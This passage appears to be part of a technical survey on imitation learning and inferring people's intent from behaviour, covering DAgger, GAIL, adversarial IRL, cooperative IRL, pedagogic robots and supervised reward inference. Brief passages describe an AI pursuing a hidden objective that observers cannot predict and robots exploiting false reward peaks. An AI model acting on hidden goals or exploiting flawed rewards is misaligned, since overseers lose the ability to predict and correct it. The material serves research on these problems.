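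For small $\epsilon$, the cost can grow with the square of $T$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts a sequence using its own last output as input. By the paper's formula, a program that errs 1% of the time on correct inputs makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

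### Asking the person again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The observer trains a clone on the person's demonstrations, runs it, and records the states it reaches. The person then says what they would have done in each of those states. The observer adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. If the clone tends to drift out of the lane, the data soon include examples of steering back.

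The guarantee now depends on the error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the clone itself reaches. It also depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards:

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the person takes over from the clone after $t$ steps with one in which the person takes over a step later. The clone takes one more action in the second run. That action is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and a wrong action makes the result worse by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ comparisons gives the bound.

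With $u = 1$, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps allows an extra cost of 1 instead of 100. In a corridor, a step the wrong way adds two steps, so $u = 2$ and the allowed extra cost is 2. But next to a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

The comparison between 100 and 1 also assumes the same error rate in both cases. DAgger's data cover a wider range of states, in which the person's actions may be harder to predict. Its full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The person has to stay available and know what they would do in situations they normally avoid.

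### Errors per step and errors per trajectory

Later theory was more favourable to cloning, at least when actions are discrete. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the length of the task may not matter at all if the observer uses the log loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes this result as entirely removing the compounding of errors in some situations.

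A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the observer has a list of $M$ deterministic policies, one of which is the person's, and discards every policy that disagrees with any of $n$ demonstrated trajectories. A policy that would go wrong somewhere in a fraction $p$ of trajectories survives with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving policy has

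$$p \leq \frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the clone goes wrong in at most 1.2% of trajectories, whether they last 10 steps or 10,000. If each step can incur a loss of up to 1, the extra loss over 100 steps is at most about 1.2. Achieving this requires no further questions to the person. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error rate per step, which Ross and Bagnell took as given, falls as the task gets longer.

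This argument requires one policy that applies at every step. If the observer has to learn a separate rule for each step, $\log M$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the dependence on length returns.

### Continuous actions

The argument also assumes that the clone usually chooses exactly the same action as the person. If the action is a steering angle, a clone that is always off by 0.01 degrees disagrees with the person at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the strict error measures used in the results for discrete actions cannot be made small for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

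Small errors can then grow exponentially. For example, a device might drift back to its centre line, so that a deviation of $x$ becomes $0.9x + u$ after a correction of $u$. The person applies no correction, and the device stays very close to the line. A clone that has learned the correction $u = 0.2x$ makes almost no error on these demonstrations, because $0.2x$ is close to zero there. But when the clone controls the device, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, so a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

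A learner could avoid this by never applying a correction, but it would then imitate the expert poorly. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner doesn't have enough data to tell apart. Both systems settle down when left alone, and each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Any close imitation of either expert destabilises one of the systems.

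They prove that the policy's error in use can therefore be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the demonstrations. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth deterministic policy, or such a policy plus noise that doesn't depend on the state. It also applies to IRL, unless the learner can experiment in the environment.

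The theorem leaves room for two remedies. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. More complicated policies can also help, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or generate actions with a diffusion model. In a simulation of a hard case, a diffusion policy did better than standard cloning, and action chunking improved it further. Applying no control was worse at first but eventually beat every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same two remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.

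### IRL as a way of copying

IRL appears to avoid the problem, because a planner with a reward function can work out what to do in unfamiliar states. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy comes out when an observer infers a reward and then plans with it in the same environment. Their answer uses the occupancy measure of a policy, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

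$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

In the house from the section on rewards, with $\gamma = 0.5$, a person who starts in the hall and goes right 73% of the time has an occupancy of 0.97 for "hall, right" and 0.36 for "hall, left". Dividing 0.97 by the sum of the two gives back 0.73. In general, each occupancy measure matches only one policy that depends on the current state alone.

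The expected total reward of a policy is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\rho_\pi(s,a)$. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the person does well compared with the best alternative, where $H(\pi)$ is a bonus for random choice. In terms of rewards (Ho and Ermon use costs, which reverses the signs), it solves

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\left[\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\right],$$

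where $\rho_E$ is the person's occupancy measure. The expression is linear in the reward and concave in the occupancy measure, so the minimum and maximum can change places. Suppose a policy is then chosen first, and it takes some action more often than the person does. Lowering the reward for that action makes the expression as negative as we like. Raising the reward does the same for an action that the policy takes too rarely. The only policy that escapes this has $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$. The reward is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the match.

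With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, IRL followed by entropy-regularised planning returns the person's own policy, including their mistakes. Restricting or penalising the reward makes the match less exact. For example, if the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the learned policy is only required to match the person's feature totals.

### Adversarial imitation

If the aim is only to act like the person in the same environment, the observer can skip the reward and match the occupancy measures directly. An exact match isn't sensible with limited data, because it would forbid every action that doesn't appear in the records. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a classifier to measure the mismatch instead. The training objective, restated in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), is to find the classifier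 $D$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\left[\rho_E(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr)\right],$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the person.

Suppose a machine in the house starts by going left and right equally often. The best classifier gives "hall, right" a 0.59 probability of coming from the person and "hall, left" 0.35. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to favour pairs that look more like the person's, so the machine goes right more often. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, with a bonus for entropy.

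This addresses compounding errors because the policy is trained in the states it reaches. If it strays into states unlike the person's, the classifier can easily tell them apart. The person doesn't have to answer any more questions, but the machine has to train in the environment or a simulation of it.

### Adversarial IRL and transfer

When GAIL has succeeded, the classifier can no longer tell the two sources apart and gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes it useless as a reward for later planning. They give the classifier a particular form so that a reward can be extracted from it:

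$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, the best $f$ is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the person's policy. This is the reward that plain cloning also gives, and it carries over poorly to changed environments. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

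The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They can absorb whatever is specific to the training environment, so that $g$ can be kept as the reward. The earlier section on rewards described the conditions under which $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state.

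In their experiments, the method matched GAIL at ordinary imitation and did much better when the dynamics changed. But restricting $g$ to states assumes that people care only about which states they are in. Someone who dislikes climbing stairs but doesn't mind being at the top has a reward that $g$ cannot represent.

### Policies with a hidden intent

Copying also goes wrong when people want different things in the same state. If half the people in cell 3 of the corridor want the book and half want the cup, a clone trained on all of them goes left half the time and right half the time. It may turn back after every step, although nobody in the data did.

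Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, address this by learning a policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ that depends on a hidden intent $x$, such as which landmark the person plans to visit next. They also learn $\zeta(x' \mid s, x)$, the probability that the intent changes to $x'$. The method starts with a guess at both and infers the most likely sequence of intents behind each demonstration. It then updates $\pi$ and $\zeta$, each by matching occupancy measures that include the intent, and repeats the inference and updates.

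The table gives the total reward on three of Seo and Unhelkar's tasks. The first two have simulated demonstrators, and the third uses recordings of people moving boxes with a robot. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that doesn't model hidden intents. The last two columns are for a version of IDIL that was given the true intents for 20% of the demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | IQ-Learn | IDIL | IDIL with labels | Accuracy of inferred intent (chance) |
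|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 93% (33%) |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 | 83% (20%) |
| Moving boxes | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 | 60% (20%) |

The hidden intent clearly helps with the landmarks, where demonstrators often do opposite things in the same place. It makes no real difference to the reward for moving boxes, although it lets the observer infer what the person is doing. The reported rewards are the best values reached during training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates.

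IDIL adds something like goal inference to imitation and has some of the same difficulties. Someone has to supply a finite set of intents. Seo and Unhelkar also note that different combinations of policy and intent can produce the same states and actions, so matching the visible behaviour doesn't determine the intents behind it. Intent labels help, and they also connect a value of $x$ to a particular landmark.

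### Doing better than the person

A clone can sometimes outperform the person it copies. In the corridor, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ who wants the book steps towards it 88% of the time and reaches it from cell 3 in about four steps on average. A clone that always takes the person's most frequent action reaches it in three, because it does not copy the person's random errors.

Discarding rare actions doesn't remove systematic errors, such as always taking the biscuit, and it can discard something the person wanted. If the person steps left 12% of the time because they occasionally want the cup, a clone that always goes right will never fetch it. Deciding whether an action was a mistake or something the person wanted requires a model of the person's errors, which copying was supposed to avoid.

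The training loss does not reward a policy for doing better than the person. If the person takes a detour, the loss counts a policy that takes the direct route as wrong wherever the two routes differ. The guarantees for cloning and DAgger only limit how much worse the copy can do than the person. An observer who wants a better policy than the person's needs another measure of success, such as a reward or a goal.

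When the situation changes, the observer can collect new demonstrations or, with DAgger, ask the person what to do. If the person is unavailable, the cloned policy can only extrapolate from the data it was trained on.

### What behaviour implies under changed conditions

Even a perfect record of what someone does in one environment may not reveal what they would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems, under assumptions that make prediction easier. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and sees the results of every action it could take. The system chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed environment.

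In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of the observed patients, 40% have good blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that fit the existing data perfectly. Their equations imply these success rates:

| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
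| Observed patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it believes the first model, and treatment 0 if it believes the second. The models make the same predictions for patients who already had good blood pressure. They differ on how the treatments would have worked for the other 60% if their blood pressure had been good, and the data contain no such cases.

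Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action. If the outcome is simply success or failure and the observer knows nothing else about the individual case, the condition for ruling out action $d^*$ because $d$ must be better reduces to

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) + P_{d^*}(z, \text{failure}) > 1,$$

where $z$ is the condition that the change imposes, and each term is the share of all observed cases under that action. In the medical example neither term can exceed 0.4, so no results, however one-sided, could have ruled out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, the data could have been enough. For instance, if treatment 1 had worked for 80% of those patients and treatment 0 had failed for half of them, the sum would be 1.17, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

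Behaviour in several environments narrows the possibilities further, much as different arrangements of locked doors did for rewards. But if the observer and the AI know that some part of the environment has changed without knowing how, the observer cannot rule out any action.

Someone observing a person usually has less information than this, because the records don't show what the person is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the AI pursues a hidden objective. If the observer assumes nothing about how that objective relates to the measured one, the AI's behaviour doesn't rule out any preference it might have in the changed environment. If at least 90% of measured successes are also successes under the hidden objective, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −0.64 and 0.82, so the observer still can't tell which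 treatment it will choose.

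## Theory of reading behaviour as a sign of intent

An observer has two main ways to interpret behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task, such as pointing. It can assume that the person is trying to be understood, and work out what someone would do to be understood. Or it can learn what the behaviour means from examples labelled with what the person wanted.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

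*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two problems with using IRL to build a helpful robot. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. And a person who knows the robot is learning has reasons to do more than make coffee efficiently, for example by showing the robot where the spare supplies are.

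"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which describes what they want. This gives the robot a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human a reason to teach it, although neither is part of the game's rules. Later papers call these assistance games. In the version closest to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the human gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone.

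In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that the human is simply making the most valuable pair:

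| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples earns the most reward from the human's own work, but the robot learns from it only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. The robot then expects $\theta$ to be 0.25 on average, so it should make nothing but staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the reward from the human's work falls by 0.02 and the reward from the robot's work rises by 4.10. Making one of each is best for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone with no robot to teach would choose it only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well rather than ones that earn the most reward.

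In simulated demonstrations on a grid with several areas of high reward, an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher also visited another good area. The robot learned the reward more accurately from the teacher. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. A robot that expects perfect behaviour is harder to teach because many different rewards have the same best path.

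The solution to such a game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and computing it assumes that both players will follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to do so. The computation is also hard, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$, most earlier solutions still covered about ten or fewer.

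### Mistaking a performance for a lesson

A robot that expects to be taught can misunderstand someone who is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person "literal" and someone who is teaching "pedagogic". They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is observing.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to make the point. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement. With even prior odds, a literal robot that sees someone on the pavement gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain of it. The average squared error of these probabilities works out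 as follows:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.25 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the two players share a payoff, none of the four combinations does worse than a literal person with a pedagogic robot, which treats the person's performance as a lesson. A pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with them as a literal robot would. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because teaching is meant to improve on plain performance. Finally, a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with them as a pedagogic robot would.

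Which robot to build also depends on what share of people are teaching. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are teaching. Milli and Dragan found that a literal robot did at least as well as a pedagogic one on real demonstrations, even when people had been given a reason to teach.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defends the pedagogic robot by arguing that a literal one can leave people unable to get what they want. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B. Each shape needs two more blocks, and the person places the first. For A, this block has to go at the side. For B, it can go at the side or on top, because the robot can then fill the other place.

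Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/4 for A. A competent literal person puts the block at the side every time if they want A and half the time if they want B, so a side placement raises the probability of A to only 0.4, and the robot finishes B. A block on top rules out A. Someone who wants A therefore can't get it, even if the robot assumes they are more rational. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A pedagogic robot takes a side placement to mean A, because it reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to rule out A.

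However, a literal person who wants B will put the block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build A. If a quarter of people want A, the literal robot builds the right shape for 75% of people, whether they teach or not. The pedagogic robot builds it for everyone who teaches, but for only 62.5% of those who don't. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the pedagogic robot's responsiveness gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is convincing for someone who uses the robot every day and can learn how it reacts, but less so for someone using it for the first time.

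### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm, giving it an instruction or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. The observer has to specify the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from, and a grounding function $\psi$ that maps each option to something the robot could do. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each choice:

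$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

If an option could stand for several trajectories, $r(\psi(c))$ is their average reward. The table gives some of their examples:

| What the person does | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two trajectories | The two trajectories | The preferred trajectory |
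| Pushes the robot's arm | All possible pushes | The planned path, smoothly bent through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Staying put from then on |
| Gives an instruction | All instructions the robot knows | Any trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Punishes the robot | Reward or punish | What the person had expected it to do |
| Leaves a room in some state | All states the room could be in | Any past behaviour that ends in that state |

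The set of options matters because the observer also learns from what the person didn't choose. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The inference in the last row of the table doesn't require any communication. If a carpet lies on the shortest route and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it.

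Suppose someone switches off a robot that is about to cross a rug. Crossing has a reward of −3 if the person minds about the rug and 1 if they don't, and staying put has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.95 if they mind and 0.27 if they don't, so an observer who started with even odds would now put the probability that they mind at 0.78. If the person could also have steered the robot round the rug, for a reward of 1 in either case, that probability would be only 0.63. The person's action is the same in both cases, and the observer usually has to guess which options they considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

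They also suggest treating the kind of feedback as itself a choice, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. To combine several pieces of feedback, the observer multiplies their probabilities, assuming that they are independent once the reward is fixed. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this to infer a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It assumes that the chance of a stop at each moment grows with the robot's accumulated mistakes, and recent mistakes can count for more. These formulas are still models of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies to them too.

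### From predicting behaviour to predicting intent

Using labelled examples to improve a behaviour model may not help an observer infer intent. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring intent. Their example has nine records of people, three with one goal and six with another. Only one kind of behaviour is ambiguous, and it occurs once with the first goal and twice with the second. The better predictor correctly gives this behaviour a probability of 1/3 under each goal, so an observer with equal priors can't use it to choose between the goals. The worse predictor wrongly gives it a probability of 2/3 under the second goal, but this produces the right odds of two to one in favour of that goal.

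The example depends on using equal priors even though the second goal is twice as common in the records. With priors that match the records, the better predictor also gives the better inferences. Still, an observer whose aim is to infer intent could train for that directly instead of training a model of behaviour and then inverting it.

Schwarzer and colleagues do this with ordinary supervised learning. For supervised reward inference, each training task supplies a set of trajectories $T$, a reward function $R$ and some states $S$ whose rewards are known. One network, $f$, turns the trajectories into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another, $g$, takes this list and a state and predicts the state's reward. Training looks for the networks that minimise

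$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Supervised goal inference and supervised action inference change what the networks predict. A hat marks a prediction:

| | Reward | Goal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Trajectories and a state | Trajectories | Trajectories and a state |
| Label | The state's reward, $r$ | Numbers that describe the task, $z$ | The right action in the state, $a$ |
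| Loss | $(\hat r - r)^2$ | $\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2$ | $\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2$ |
| What the labeller must know | How good the state is | Which numbers determine the task, and their values | The best action, in the robot's own motor commands |

The definitions allow other losses. Schwarzer and colleagues expect reward labels to be the easiest to collect in many real situations. Nobody knows how to describe many tasks as a short list of numbers, and labelling even a simple task with joint movements can take expertise. Action labels also prevent the robot from becoming better at the task than the labeller.

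The labelled states don't have to come from the observed behaviour, because the trajectories identify the task and the labels show what is rewarded in it. In the corridor, 90 of the 100 people who walked right wanted the cup in cell 0, but none of the recorded walks went there. With labels only for cells 3, 4 and 5, the network would have to extrapolate the reward in cell 0, which is where a helper needs to go. The labelled states should therefore cover everywhere the robot might go while it learns from the inferred reward. When the labels left gaps, Schwarzer and colleagues sometimes found false peaks in the inferred reward, which the robot learned to exploit.

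### Why squared error gives the best expected return

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training tasks, supervised reward inference becomes Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method could expect a higher return from the same behaviour. The proof starts with what the network learns to predict. If it predicts a reward of $c$ for state $s$ after seeing behaviour $T$, its expected squared error is

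$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - R(s))^2 \mid T\right] = (c - \bar R(s))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R(s) \mid T),$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward of the state across all the tasks that could have produced this behaviour, weighted by their probability. The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the best prediction is $\bar R(s)$, called the posterior mean. If the wanted object has a reward of 1, the walk to the right implies a reward of 0.9 for the cup's cell and 0.1 for the book's.

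As in Bayesian IRL, a machine that plans with this average reward maximises its expected return under the true one. Once the machine has fixed its policy $\pi$, the states it visits don't depend on which reward is the true one, so the order of averaging makes no difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(S_t)\right].$$

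Ramachandran and Amir proved this for finite sets of states, and Schwarzer and colleagues extend it to continuous ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same result for the phase in which the robot acts alone, so the robot in their example could act as if $\theta$ were 0.25.

As the number of training tasks grows, the average loss on them approaches the expected loss for every setting of the networks at once. The best-fitting prediction therefore approaches $\bar R$ uniformly across all states and all behaviour that can occur, even if the number of labelled states per task stays fixed. Once every predicted reward is within $\delta$ of $\bar R$, the predicted value of any policy is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The policy with the highest predicted value is then at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gap is at most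 0.2.

The theorem assumes bounded returns, labelled states that cover every state the machine can reach, and a family of networks that can represent $\bar R$. It also assumes that training finds the networks with the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee in practice. There is no estimate of how many tasks are enough. $\bar R$ must also be continuous, which it may not be if the reward jumps at the moment of success, as in one of the robot tasks that Schwarzer and colleagues use.

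The proof doesn't apply to goals and actions, because expected return is linear in the reward but generally not in a goal's coordinates or an action. Squared error still trains the network to predict an average. If half the people who walk right want the object in cell 0 and half want the one in cell 6, the average goal is cell 3, where there is nothing to fetch, and the average of a step left and a step right is standing still. Goal inference can avoid this by using one number per object as the label, since the averages are then the probabilities of the objects. Averaging does no harm when the behaviour leaves little doubt about the goal.

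### What the guarantee depends on

Even Bayes-optimal inference is limited by how much the behaviour reveals about the goal. In one test by Schwarzer and colleagues, a robot arm reaches for the point $o + \alpha(g - o)$, where $g$ is the goal's horizontal position and $o$ is a fixed point. With $\alpha = -1$, the arm goes to the mirror image of the goal. It performs the task poorly, but an observer that has learned the pattern can recover the goal exactly. With $\alpha = 0$, the arm would go to the same place whatever the goal, and the best possible inference would be the average over all tasks.

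The optimum is also only best on average across people. A helper that maximises $\bar R$ in the corridor brings the cup every time, so the ten people in 100 who wanted the book never get it. Only more informative behaviour, such as a longer walk, would help them.

The assumption that behaviour stays the same between training and use applies to what people want as well as how they act. Suppose nine in ten people in a building want the cup, and everybody starts by walking right to collect a tray. A network trained on records from this building would give the cup a probability of 0.9 when someone walks right, although the walk is no evidence of what they want. It would still predict 0.9 in another building where only half the people want the cup. An observer that had learned a behaviour model, as in the work of Shah and colleagues, could keep the model and replace the prior. An observer trained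 to predict intent directly learns the two together, so it needs new labels or some other correction when either changes.

Labels avoid the impossibility theorem because they add information that behaviour can't supply, but somebody has to choose them. When a person takes a biscuit now instead of waiting for a cake, the labeller has to record either that they wanted the biscuit or that they wanted the cake and were bad at waiting. The network will learn to reproduce either judgement, and the theoretical guarantee of optimal performance holds only by the standard of the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the true rewards from a simulator, and describe estimating rewards from people's preferences, occasional annotations or facial expressions as an open problem. Such signals are also behaviour, so using them as labels again requires an assumption about how people express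 what they want.

### Which label survives a change of dynamics

Rewiring the robot in the corridor doesn't change how people behave, so the trained networks still interpret their behaviour correctly. As in the first section, a robot that has inferred a reward or a goal can then make a new plan, but one that has inferred actions will keep choosing the wrong actions until somebody relabels them.

If the corridor changes, for instance because somebody blocks one end, people may behave differently. Reward labels don't protect against this, since the observer may infer the wrong reward before any planning begins.

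Even when people behave as before, a reward label may not transfer if it describes how to do the task as well as what the person wants. In their robot experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues use shaped rewards, which also reward intermediate steps such as grasping an object. A robot with a weaker gripper might do better to push the object, but a reward learned from these labels would still favour grasping it.

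## Simulated experiments in which the true intent is known

An inference about a real person's intent is hard to check, because usually nobody knows for certain what the person wanted. In a simulation, a researcher can choose a reward or goal, program a demonstrator to pursue it imperfectly, and hide it from the observer. The researcher can then measure how far the observer's answer is from the truth.

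### Learning how a simulated person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer can learn how someone's planning goes wrong. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who blames the delay on a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

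The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with walls. Seven cells in each grid had a reward or a penalty, and a move could slip sideways. There were six basic demonstrators:

| Demonstrator | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Perfectly |
| Myopic | Sees only rewards that are close by |
| Naive | Gives in to a small reward on the way to a large one, without having foreseen the temptation |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid it |
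| Overconfident | Underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties |
| Underconfident | Overestimates that chance and makes wide detours |

Each demonstrator also had a noisy version, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, so there were twelve demonstrators in all. The observer received 8,000 complete policies for each.

The observer represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate ten rounds of the usual calculation of values. For 7,000 of the policies, the observer also received the true rewards, and it trained the network to turn those rewards into the demonstrator's policies. It then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards for each of the remaining 1,000 policies by starting with a guess and adjusting it until the network's output matched the policy.

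A second version had no known rewards. It first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a perfect or a Boltzmann planner and used them without further adjustment. They scored every method by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table separates the averages for noiseless and noisy demonstrators:

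| Method | Noiseless | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact near-perfect planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

When the demonstrators were noiseless, an observer that assumed perfect planning did as well as one that learned the planner, although five of the six demonstrators had a bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator often still ends up at the best cell. An observer that identifies this cell can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying, so a high score doesn't show that it recovered the other six rewards.

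Knowing some of the rewards raised the average score by only three points over learning everything together, and it lowered the score for the overconfident demonstrator from 86.7% to 82.1%. Learning everything together probably did well because it started from a perfect planner, which was close to the truth for most of the demonstrators. Without that start, its score fell to 2.6%, as expected from the impossibility theorem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice" but a good source of intuition.

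### Why the exact planner did worse on average

To measure how much accuracy was lost by using networks, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of how a near-perfect planner would act (last row of the table). For a demonstrator who planned perfectly, this obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. The network therefore lost about 11 percentage points even when there was no bias to learn. They concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases, and that for the foreseeable future observers would need some built-in knowledge of how people err.

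The results for noiseless demonstrators support this. Learning the planner did no better than assuming the demonstrators were perfect and using the same kind of network, and the exact calculation scored about nine points higher than both.

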